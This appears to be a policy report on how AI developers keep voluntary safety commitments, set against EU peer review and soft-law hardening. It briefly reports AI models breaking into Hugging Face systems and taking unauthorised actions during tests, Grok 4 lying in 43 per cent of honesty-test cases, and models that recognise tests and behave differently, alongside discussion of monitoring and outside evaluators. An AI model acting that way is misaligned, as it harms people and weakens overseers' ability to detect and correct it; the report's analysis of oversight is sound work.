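The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It sets out safeguards that the whole industry would need to keep catastrophic risks low, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, has the same structure.

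Anthropic's old promise to pause was never absolute, though many people outside the company thought it was binding. According to Williams and Freund, a footnote in the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, extended this exception to any case where a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

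The second version had also relaxed some details. Anthropic had originally planned to apply stricter safeguards to a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. It decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require those safeguards, and made it a trigger for more testing instead. It also extended the time allowed between full evaluations from three months to six.

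The 2026 version changed another threshold. Anthropic had promised that once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company would make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new threshold, a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one, is harder to reach, and Anthropic now only recommends that developers make such a case.

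Anthropic still makes some firm promises. It says it will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons and publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also says it will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if it has strong evidence that all of its competitors' safeguards are good and its own are not yet as good. Both conditions depend on Anthropic's judgment of what its competitors are doing, and the company warns that it will often lack the information to tell.

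Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with its promise at Seoul to halt. The policy describes how the company might go ahead even after judging that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk. Anthropic would have to explain its decision and get approval from its board and from the trust that helps govern the company.

### Was the revision justified?

In announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons for it. The science of testing models is too immature to show clearly when a model has crossed a threshold. Governments have been slow to act on AI safety. The company also might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards without help. On this last point, it cites a RAND report that describes security against theft by the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

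These reasons all involve competition. Anthropic argues that if it paused and others did not, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

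The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent", and that Anthropic has given up a valuable record of not breaking its commitments lightly. He accepts that ending the experiment with such commitments is better than pretending it works. He also says many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

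Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, replies in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy's original aims never required ironclad commitments. He hoped, for example, that if many companies adopted a safeguard voluntarily, lawmakers would find it easier to require it later.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives, which were for Anthropic to keep its promise and fall behind, or to leave the promise in the policy and use the escape clause. They think it is better to admit that a promise will not hold. They also note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. But they worry that other companies will weaken their own frameworks without becoming more open in return.

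Anthropic's reasons are plausible and describe a real problem, but they should worry anyone relying on voluntary promises. A promise to pause is useful mainly when rivals are racing and no law will stop them, and Anthropic gave those same conditions as its reasons for withdrawing the promise. It did so before any careful developer had paused while others raced ahead, a situation that the policy itself says "has not yet arisen". Governments similarly removed milestones from their EU recovery plans before the deadline.

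### What the old policy achieved

The old policy did influence Anthropic while the burden of following it was moderate. In May 2025 the company switched on its third level of safeguards, mostly to make it harder for people to get help with chemical and biological weapons. Its staff had to build software that checks users' requests and the model's answers and blocks dangerous content.

Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in some cases even though it could not tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. A company that wanted only to satisfy the letter of its policy could have used that uncertainty to wait. But the safeguards cost what Anthropic calls a reasonable amount, so the case does not show that it would have kept a ruinous promise. The account of its motives also comes from the company itself.

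Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing before release from months to days. Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a minimum length for tests, so a company could make such a cut without breaking them.

### The pauses of summer 2026

Developers have also slowed down without having clearly promised to. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. One of its models had taken unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

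*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. That could have made delays especially unwelcome, but it could also have made another accident more expensive. Both had just been embarrassed, and they needed some time to fix the problem in any case.

In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of the leading AI developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. They wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The statement now has 1,386 signatories, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it.

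Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic announced its next delay, which did not follow an accident, on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and make the model's behaviour more reliable.

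The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. And it paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause may be the most expensive measure, because a company that holds back a trained model has already paid to train it.

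Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, the delay could use up half of its lead.

The effect on safety may be much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks this is a slight underestimate. The number is low largely because Anthropic continues its other research during the delay. It measures only the time the world gains, so the delay could cause Anthropic large losses and still do little to slow AI.

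It is hard to tell how expensive the pause was. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and needed its computers for the later stages of training anyway. No public information rules this out. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. The essay also contained other news, so the rise is weak evidence about the effect of the pause, but investors do not seem to have expected a large loss.

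Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving AI capabilities. Lifland estimates that this wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would do more than the six-week delay, pushing back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

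Critics consider that far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 km per hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the wait Anthropic has adopted. Competition probably explains much of the difference. A company can accept a longer delay if its rivals must wait too, as Anthropic argued when it withdrew its promise to pause.

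### Shallow and deep compliance

An action that requires a sacrifice counts as deep compliance only if the company had promised to take it. By that standard, most of what developers have done is shallow compliance, and it is unclear whether their largest sacrifices count as compliance at all.

| What developers did | Had they promised it? | Likely cost | Kind of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 White House signatories reported their models' capabilities | Yes | Very low | Shallow |
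| Ten of 16 Seoul signatories published a safety framework by the deadline | Yes | Low | Shallow |
| Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards in May 2025 | Yes, in its own policy | Moderate | Partly deep |
| OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in summer 2026 | Not clearly | Moderate | Unclear |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining in November 2026 | Not clearly | Moderate or high | Unclear |

The last two rows are unclear because the Seoul commitments could be read to require a pause when safeguards are inadequate. But Amodei attributes the November delay to a recent decision to set a higher standard, not to a threshold in an existing policy. Anthropic's policy would have required a delay only if the company had a clear lead or its competitors had demonstrably better safeguards.

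In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, but it then slowed down twice within the same year. Its leaders' view of the danger and pressure from staff, accidents and possible legislation apparently mattered more than whether a promise was in force. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not. Its conduct is therefore hard to predict from its promises, and a change of leadership or closer competition could end this restraint without the company breaking any promise.

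## Do peer review and public exposure raise compliance?

Peer review and publicity often get governments and companies to publish a plan or a report, but have rarely been enough to make them do something burdensome. EU governments reviewed one another's employment policies for years, and the clearest effect was on how officials described and measured problems. Finance ministers had more success in curbing one another's tax breaks, with help from binding law. AI developers have so far answered criticism mainly with documents, though outside evaluators have recently begun working inside two of them.

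### How the open method of coordination works

EU leaders named the open method of coordination at a summit in Lisbon in March 2000, borrowing the procedure from the employment strategy. It runs in a cycle:

1. Governments agree on common goals. At Lisbon, for example, they aimed to raise the share of working-age people with jobs from 61 per cent to about 70 per cent by 2010.
2. They choose indicators, such as the employment rate, so that they can compare countries.
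3. Each government writes a national plan that turns the goals into its own policies, and reports on its progress.
4. The Commission and the other governments review the reports. In some years the Council also sends recommendations to individual countries.
5. The governments adjust the goals if necessary and start again.

According to Copeland and ter Haar, the method is supposed to influence governments by helping officials learn from policies that worked elsewhere and by giving them a standard to meet, set out in guidelines and indicators.

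### What the case studies found

Two collections of case studies examine how the method worked inside national ministries: *The Open Method of Co-ordination in Action* (2005), edited by Jonathan Zeitlin and Philippe Pochet, and *Changing European Employment and Welfare Regimes* (2009), edited by Martin Heidenreich and Zeitlin.

Both found that officials had adopted new ideas, such as lifelong learning and "activation", which means helping and pressing unemployed people to find work as well as paying them benefits. Governments collected better statistics, and ministries that had seldom worked together had to write joint reports. The evidence that governments changed their policies because of the method was weaker, since most reforms also had domestic causes. Countries seldom copied policies directly from one another, and the process mostly involved a small circle of officials.

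Copeland and ter Haar thought such studies covered too few countries and subjects and focused more on shifts in thinking than on changes in the law, so they counted new measures instead. They found substantial evidence that governments responded to the Council's recommendations as well as to the common guidelines, but cautioned that governments had negotiated those recommendations themselves.

Outside advice may work by helping people who already agree with it. In *Persuasion through reinforcement*, Ma (2019) compared 1,960 pieces of European Semester advice to 26 countries with the reform plans their governments had submitted a few weeks earlier. Governments were more likely to carry out advice that matched their plans. A Commission official told Ma that one minority government wanted recommendations as "leverage" to get its reforms through. Another official said it was important for the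 advice to match what governments wanted to do.

We would also see Ma's statistical result if the advice had no effect, because a government that planned a reform in April might well have gone ahead anyway. But the interviews make some effect plausible. A safety team at an AI company could use a public promise or a critical outside report in the same way when colleagues want to launch a model sooner.

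### Why governments went easy on one another

Every government that reviewed others was also reviewed, so an official who attacked another country's pension policy could expect the same when his own country's turn came. Many peer review meetings in the employment strategy were also friendly by design. A host country presented a policy it considered successful to officials from countries that had chosen to attend.

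Governments wrote their reports with the reviewers in mind. According to Copeland and ter Haar, those that wanted to look like "good students" tended to recycle existing national programmes, stress whatever agreed with European priorities and hide the differences. Newspapers paid little attention to these long, technical reports, so a government that did badly seldom had to answer for it at home.

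Publicity did not always raise compliance, because it puts little pressure on a government whose voters think it is right. In February 2001 EU finance ministers formally reprimanded Ireland for tax cuts and spending plans that they thought would overheat its economy. This was their first such reprimand, and the Irish press covered it heavily. The Irish finance minister, Charlie McCreevy, refused to change his budget. Ireland had a large surplus and one of the fastest-growing economies in Europe, and much of the public took his side.

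Exposure is harder to ignore under a "comply or explain" procedure. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU financial regulator, uses one for its non-binding guidelines. Each national regulator has to declare whether it will follow a guideline and, if it won't, explain why. German officials compared this procedure to the pillory.

Hartlapp traced four of these guidelines in Germany, and all four took effect. The German financial regulator put three of them into its own circulars or information sheets, and the government changed national rules because of two. Public exposure was only one reason. Germany already regulated these subjects, the regulator had long used circulars, and officials had resolved most of their objections while ESMA was writing the guidelines. But a direct question to one regulator about one guideline is harder to evade than an annual report on everything.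 Nobody asks the signatories of the Seoul commitments such questions.

### Tax breaks that governments gave up

The strongest evidence for peer review comes from the Code of Conduct for business taxation. EU finance ministers adopted it in December 1997 because they thought governments were luring one another's companies with special tax deals. The code had no legal force, but governments promised to withdraw their harmful tax measures and introduce no new ones.

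The code treated a tax measure as suspect if it taxed some business activity at much less than the country's normal rate. A measure was more suspect if only foreign companies could use it, if a company could qualify without any real activity in the country, or if the rules were not public.

Officials from every member state, chaired by the British minister Dawn Primarolo, then examined more than 270 measures. Their November 1999 report listed 66 as harmful. Of these, 40 were in member states, 3 in Gibraltar and 23 in other dependent or associated territories, such as Jersey and the Netherlands Antilles. Some governments recorded their objections in footnotes, but their measures stayed on the list.

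In 2003 the finance ministers accepted that the changes governments had made or proposed would deal with all 66 tax breaks. Some companies that already had them kept them for several more years, in a few cases until 2010 or later. The results were still much better than those of the employment strategy, even though governments valued the tax breaks.

Several things besides peer pressure contributed to this.

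Binding law was probably the most important factor. EU treaties restrict state aid, which includes tax breaks that favour particular companies, and the Commission can order a government to recover the money. In 1998 it published a notice on how it would apply these rules to business taxes. In July 2001, while governments were still discussing when to withdraw their measures, it opened formal investigations into 11 tax schemes in eight countries. A government that refused to give up a measure voluntarily therefore risked losing it anyway, and its companies could face large bills for back taxes.

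Governments also had a direct interest in one another's compliance. A Belgian scheme that attracted a multinational's profits cost other treasuries money, whereas high youth unemployment in Italy did little harm to Sweden. Governments also acted together, so none had to give up a tax break while its rivals kept theirs. The ministers negotiated the code as part of a package with two binding laws, one on savings and one on payments between related companies, which let them trade concessions.

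Finally, governments often found a replacement that the code allowed. Ireland ended the special 10 per cent rate in Dublin's financial centre but introduced a rate of 12.5 per cent for almost all trading companies. Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man replaced their regimes for foreign-owned companies with a zero rate for most companies. Each of the listed tax breaks ended, but multinationals could still pay very little tax in some of the same places.

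AI developers have a similar interest in their rivals' conduct, because a company that skips safety tests can launch sooner. But they have no agreed list of harmful practices and face no counterpart to the state aid investigations.

### Grades and questionnaires for AI companies

Some parts of the open method now exist for AI. The G7 agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, and the OECD launched a reporting framework for it in February 2025. Developers answer the same questions about how they identify risks and how they test and protect their models, and the OECD publishes the answers online.

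Twenty organisations had submitted answers under the OECD's reporting framework by April 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta and xAI had not. The framework resembles the national reports in the employment strategy, but with even less review. The OECD does not grade the answers or check whether they are true, and the framework has no numerical targets.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of independent experts grades AI companies. Between December 2024 and July 2025, Anthropic rose from C to C+, OpenAI from D+ to C, Google DeepMind from D+ to C− and Meta from F to D. The Chinese company Zhipu fell from D to F. The institute changed its criteria between the two editions, so it is unclear how much the companies improved. In July, no company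 scored above D for its plans to control AI that surpasses humans.

The index relies on public documents and an optional company survey. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) contains OpenAI's answers. The institute asked whether the company had commissioned outside tests before releasing a particular model and, if so, who had done them and which risks they covered. OpenAI named the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and wrote that they had received early versions of its o3 model. Such questions are much more specific than the commitments. But companies supply the answers themselves, so a high grade may partly reflect how well a company describes itself.

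The index recorded at least one effect of publicity. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its full whistleblowing policy. It did so after journalists revealed that it made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI also released former employees from most of those agreements, so it changed its conduct as well as its documents. The journalists had found something specific and embarrassing that current and former staff cared about.

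Repeated ratings do not seem to produce steady progress. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores how much developers disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when developers supplied information directly to the researchers, then fell to 40 in 2025. The fall is partly because the index assessed a different set of companies and used tougher criteria, but Meta and Mistral AI also became considerably less open. Results under the EU's hate speech code had risen and fallen similarly.

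IBM led the 2025 transparency index with 95 points. It had also promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework, but METR listed none from the company in December 2025. A company can score very well on a measure that suits it and ignore another promise.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* uses a test of accountability that helps explain why ratings have had so little effect. Outsiders must be able to observe what a company does, make it justify itself before a competent body, and impose consequences if its answer is unsatisfactory. A rating lets outsiders observe some of what a company does, but it neither makes the company justify itself nor imposes consequences. The paper ranks voluntary commitments as the weakest in design of the six AI governance arrangements it compares, though this is one author's judgment.

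### Two late reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It had promised in the White House commitments to publish one for every significant new model. Google said that the release was experimental and that a report would follow when the model became generally available. But by the end of March, anyone could use the model for free.

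Journalists and researchers pointed out the omission, and on 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a six-page document. Experts complained that it contained very little about dangerous capabilities. A fuller version followed at the end of April. In August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told Time magazine that it had given Britain's AI Security Institute access to the model only after releasing it.

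Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, publishing a safety report and a separate assessment under its Frontier Safety Framework at launch. The criticism may have led Google to publish on time. Timely publication has some practical value because outsiders can object before a model has been in use for weeks. It does not show that Google tested the newer model more thoroughly or would have delayed it if the results had been bad.

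xAI took much longer to respond. It published a draft safety framework on 10 February 2025, just in time for the summit in France, and promised a revised version within three months. The draft applied only to future models. The deadline passed on 10 May, and The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, drew attention to it. xAI still published nothing.

On 9 July xAI released Grok 4, again without a safety report. This time people at rival companies joined the critics. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's approach to safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless". On 20 August, 102 days after its own deadline, xAI published the framework and a report on Grok 4.

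The framework set some numerical limits, which few other companies had done. One allowed a model to lie in up to half the cases in an honesty test. Grok 4 lied in 43 per cent, so it met the limit without any change. xAI also described filters that block questions about biological and chemical weapons. These do affect the model's behaviour, but it is unclear whether xAI added them because of the criticism.

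Public exposure may not have been the main reason xAI published its framework. The company had ignored its critics for three months, and it published within three weeks of 2 August, when the EU's legal obligations for developers of general-purpose AI began to apply. It had also just agreed to sign the safety chapter of the GPAI Code, which requires a written framework.

### Evaluators inside the companies

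Both episodes were about documents because outsiders could see only documents. Evaluators embedded in a company, with access to its internal systems, might reveal what it does in practice.

In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that in private negotiations both companies had sought considerable control over publication, because they feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals.

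Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, describes the terms. Anthropic has three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest, Anthropic decides what evaluators see, and they need its approval to publish anything. METR is the only evaluator at the highest level, where Anthropic has no veto over publication. The Reuters story may have encouraged Anthropic to give up its veto, but the two sides had probably settled most of the contract by then.

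OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Apollo and Transluce have published the most about their terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | A team that OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
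| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many past transcripts |
| Who publishes | METR, without Anthropic's approval | Apollo, in two reports | Transluce, which has editorial control |
| What the company may redact | Material in agreed categories, with Anthropic deciding what belongs in them | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
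| Further limits on publication | None announced | Nothing from talks with staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| May the evaluator explain how redactions affected its work? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The right to explain redactions matters because none of these evaluators can publish everything it finds. With an explanation, readers can at least learn that something is missing and whether the evaluator thinks it is important. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as an essential part of the agreement.

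Transluce works under the tightest of these limits. Developers often use their newest models internally before releasing them. These are the models the public knows least about, and it will learn nothing about them from Transluce. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the full version of the assessment. Transluce warns in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. It is taking no payment from OpenAI and plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

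The other two agreements are with METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire, by contrast, will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He considers all four organisations good choices and accepts that the programme may satisfy the White House accord, which requires companies to work with outside evaluators. But he thinks it clearly falls short of Altman's promise.

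Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to its staff. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone not on an approved list. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other people, that the industry has no standards for this work yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

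OpenAI has kept the loosely worded promise but so far has not kept the exact one. However, no one forced the company to admit evaluators, and their access goes well beyond what the Seoul commitments require.

### What METR's first reports revealed

On 20 October, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. The review began under older terms, which let Anthropic block it or cut any part of it. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic did neither, although the review was critical. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low in July, but thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough, and gave little credit to Anthropic's safeguards. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably detect a high risk. It recommended that Anthropic test its whole monitoring system against a determined attacker.

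METR published two more reports on 5 November, both on how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic wrote in public and in private. The public version of its August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. The private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Raters relying on public documents could not have seen this difference.

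But readers cannot check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, a broader right than the October announcement described. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the same details would help outsiders judge the danger.

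It is too early to say whether METR's findings have changed what Anthropic does. The company announced its six-week training delay less than four weeks after the November reports, but the timing alone does not show that the reports caused the delay. NPR reports that the findings on acceleration prompted calls for new regulation. Exposure may therefore influence developers partly by making a law more likely, as it did with the European carmakers.

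### How independent are the evaluators?

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but METR has less authority, because a bank cannot send its examiners away. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

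Gyges wrote in September, before the terms were public, and METR's later reports were more critical than one would expect from a captive evaluator. The point about authority still holds, because METR can say publicly that a safeguard is weak but cannot make Anthropic fix it or stop a model.

Evaluators also need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that developers seldom make standardised safety claims that an outsider could prove or disprove. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it, a problem that inspectors of tax codes and phone sockets did not face.

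Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic thinks a pooled fund or governments should eventually pay for evaluations, but neither arrangement exists yet, so it pays one of its other evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators and protect their access and independence.

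## What happens to compliance when European soft law becomes binding?

Companies often start doing what a coming law will require before it takes effect. But when they can choose which of their promises will gain legal weight, they tend to drop some of the expensive ones beforehand. Scholars call it hardening when a non-binding rule gains binding force or legal consequences, which can happen in several ways.

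### How a soft rule gains force

Lawmakers can replace a voluntary promise with legislation. Phone makers' voluntary agreements on chargers were replaced by a 2022 directive that requires phones sold in the EU to have a USB-C socket. The requirement applies to every manufacturer, whether or not it signed the earlier agreements.

Without new legislation, a court can also give a recommendation some effect by using it to interpret binding laws, but the court cannot make the recommendation itself binding.

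Finally, a statute can make a voluntary code a benchmark for legal compliance. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce certain risks to society, but leaves them much of the choice of how. The Commission can recognise a code as a suitable way to reduce those risks and then use it to judge whether a platform has met its legal duty. Platforms may still refuse to sign. The codes on hate speech and disinformation both gained legal weight in this way.

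### What judges have done with recommendations

The court route rests on *Salvatore Grimaldi v Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (C-322/88), a 1989 case about occupational diseases in which the Court of Justice required national judges to consider recommendations. This duty matters most when a recommendation helps to explain a national law that implements it, or when the recommendation supplements binding EU rules. The Court added that it would look at a measure's content, because the label "recommendation" does not prove that the measure is non-binding.

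The Court still uses this formula. Hubkova (2021) complains that the Court applied it "quite mechanically" in a case about the European Banking Authority's advice to Bulgaria's central bank.

*EU soft law in the member states* (Eliantonio, Korkea-aho and Ştefan, 2021), a study of ten countries, found that national judges consider soft law. The weight they give it varies a great deal.

Kovacs, Toth and Forgacs (2016), in *Effects of European Soft Law at National Administrative Courts*, even claim that administrative courts treat EU soft law as binding in practice. Their best evidence comes from telecoms, where the Commission recommended a method in 2009 for setting the fees that phone companies charge one another for connecting calls. A binding directive required national regulators to take "the utmost account" of such recommendations and to explain any departure to the Commission, which could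 veto some of their decisions.

A Dutch dispute over whether these fees could include a share of a company's fixed costs reached the Court of Justice. In 2016 the Court ruled that national judges could depart from the recommendation only because of the facts of the case, such as unusual features of the national market. This made the recommendation nearly binding, mostly because of the directive.

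Without such a directive, judges have been much freer. In the *Expedia* case of 2012, the Court held that national competition authorities did not have to follow a Commission notice on agreements too small to matter. *Competition soft law in national courts* (2016), a study of 103 competition cases in Germany, France, the Netherlands and Britain, found that one set of guidelines, on agreements between suppliers and distributors, accounted for 62 per cent of the references to Commission guidelines and most of the judges' endorsements. The Commission's guidance on dominant companies received 8 per cent of the references, and judges rejected or ignored it more often than not.

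Kovacs and colleagues draw much of their evidence from Hungarian courts, but Láncos (2022), in *The Many Facets of EU Soft Law*, finds only sporadic use of EU soft law there. Telecoms may be unusual, because few other recommendations are backed by a directive and a Commission veto.

### How long does hardening take?

| Subject | First promise | Legal force | Delay | What kind of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
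| Car emissions | 1998 | 2009 | 11 years | A regulation gave each manufacturer a limit, with fines for exceeding it from 2012 |
| Phone chargers | 2009 | 2022 | 13 years | A directive required USB-C on new phones from December 2024 |
| Women on company boards | 2011 | 2022 | 11 years | A directive set a target for June 2026 and rules on selecting directors for companies that miss it |
| Hate speech | 2016 | 2025 | 9 years | The code stayed voluntary but became a yardstick, with yearly audits |
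| Disinformation | 2018 | 2025 | 7 years | The same |

Full legislation took 11 to 13 years in the three subjects that reached it, and companies then had at least two more years before they had to comply. The two codes took less time but gained much less legal force.

The length of the delay also depends on the starting date. For company boards, the count starts in March 2011, when Viviane Reding, then the EU's justice commissioner, asked listed companies to pledge that women would hold 30 per cent of their board seats by 2015 and 40 per cent by 2020. Counting from 1996, when the Council recommended that governments promote women in decision-making, would make the delay 26 years.

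Only 24 companies signed Reding's pledge in the first year. The Commission proposed a law in November 2012, but opposing governments delayed it for most of a decade. Some countries acted sooner. France passed its own quota law in January 2011, and the share of women on the boards of its largest listed companies rose from about 12 per cent in 2010 to over 40 per cent in 2017, when the EU average was still only about a quarter.

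### Rules that stayed soft or became softer

The table leaves out the many soft rules that never hardened, so it cannot show how likely hardening is. Hartlapp (2019) cites an estimate that soft instruments made up about 12 per cent of the EU legislation in force in the early 2000s, not counting the many that have no official classification. The EU's employment guidelines, for instance, began in 1997, and governments still face no penalty for ignoring them.

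Some binding rules have instead become softer. *Explaining the transformations of law* (Saurugger and Terpan, 2019) traces the history of the Stability and Growth Pact, which limits government deficits to 3 per cent of GDP and debt to 60 per cent. The limits were binding, but finance ministers had to vote for any sanctions. When France and Germany ran excessive deficits in 2002 and 2003, the other ministers did not punish them, and in 2005 governments loosened the rules.

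After 2010, during the debt crisis, the EU tightened its budget rules. When the Commission proposes a fine, the fine now takes effect unless a large majority of governments votes against it.

Governments had broken the rules in both periods, so breaches alone do not explain why the rules hardened only in the second. Saurugger and Terpan rate each crisis from 3 to 6 according to how threatening, surprising and urgent it was, and they give the first a 3 and the second a 6. The politics had also changed. In 2005 France and Germany led the reform of rules they had broken, but after 2009 Germany wanted stricter rules and the EU institutions supported it. This account is plausible but hardly tested, because the ratings are a matter of judgment and there are only two episodes.

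A severe crisis is not enough to make soft law binding either. After large numbers of migrants arrived in 2015, the EU relied more on recommendations and informal agreements, and for a time its new soft measures on migration outnumbered the binding ones. Terpan and Saurugger (2022), in *Does Soft Law Trigger Differentiation and Disintegration?*, conclude that a crisis leads to binding law only under certain conditions. One is that a small group of governments and institutions can build a large coalition for it. EU renewable energy law softened too. According to *Softening the surface but hardening the core?*, the directive for 2030 has no binding national targets, unlike the previous directive, although the Commission has tried to gain more control over how governments carry it out.

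A rule can also become formally binding and change little. In 2016 the Council cancelled the fines that Spain and Portugal faced for their deficits. The sanctions for economic imbalances had no clear effect either.

### The disinformation code before it counted

The disinformation code shows most clearly what companies do when a voluntary promise is about to gain legal weight. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed the first version in October 2018. It contained 21 commitments, such as closing fake accounts, labelling political advertisements and cutting off advertising money to sites that spread disinformation. Most of the commitments were too general for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

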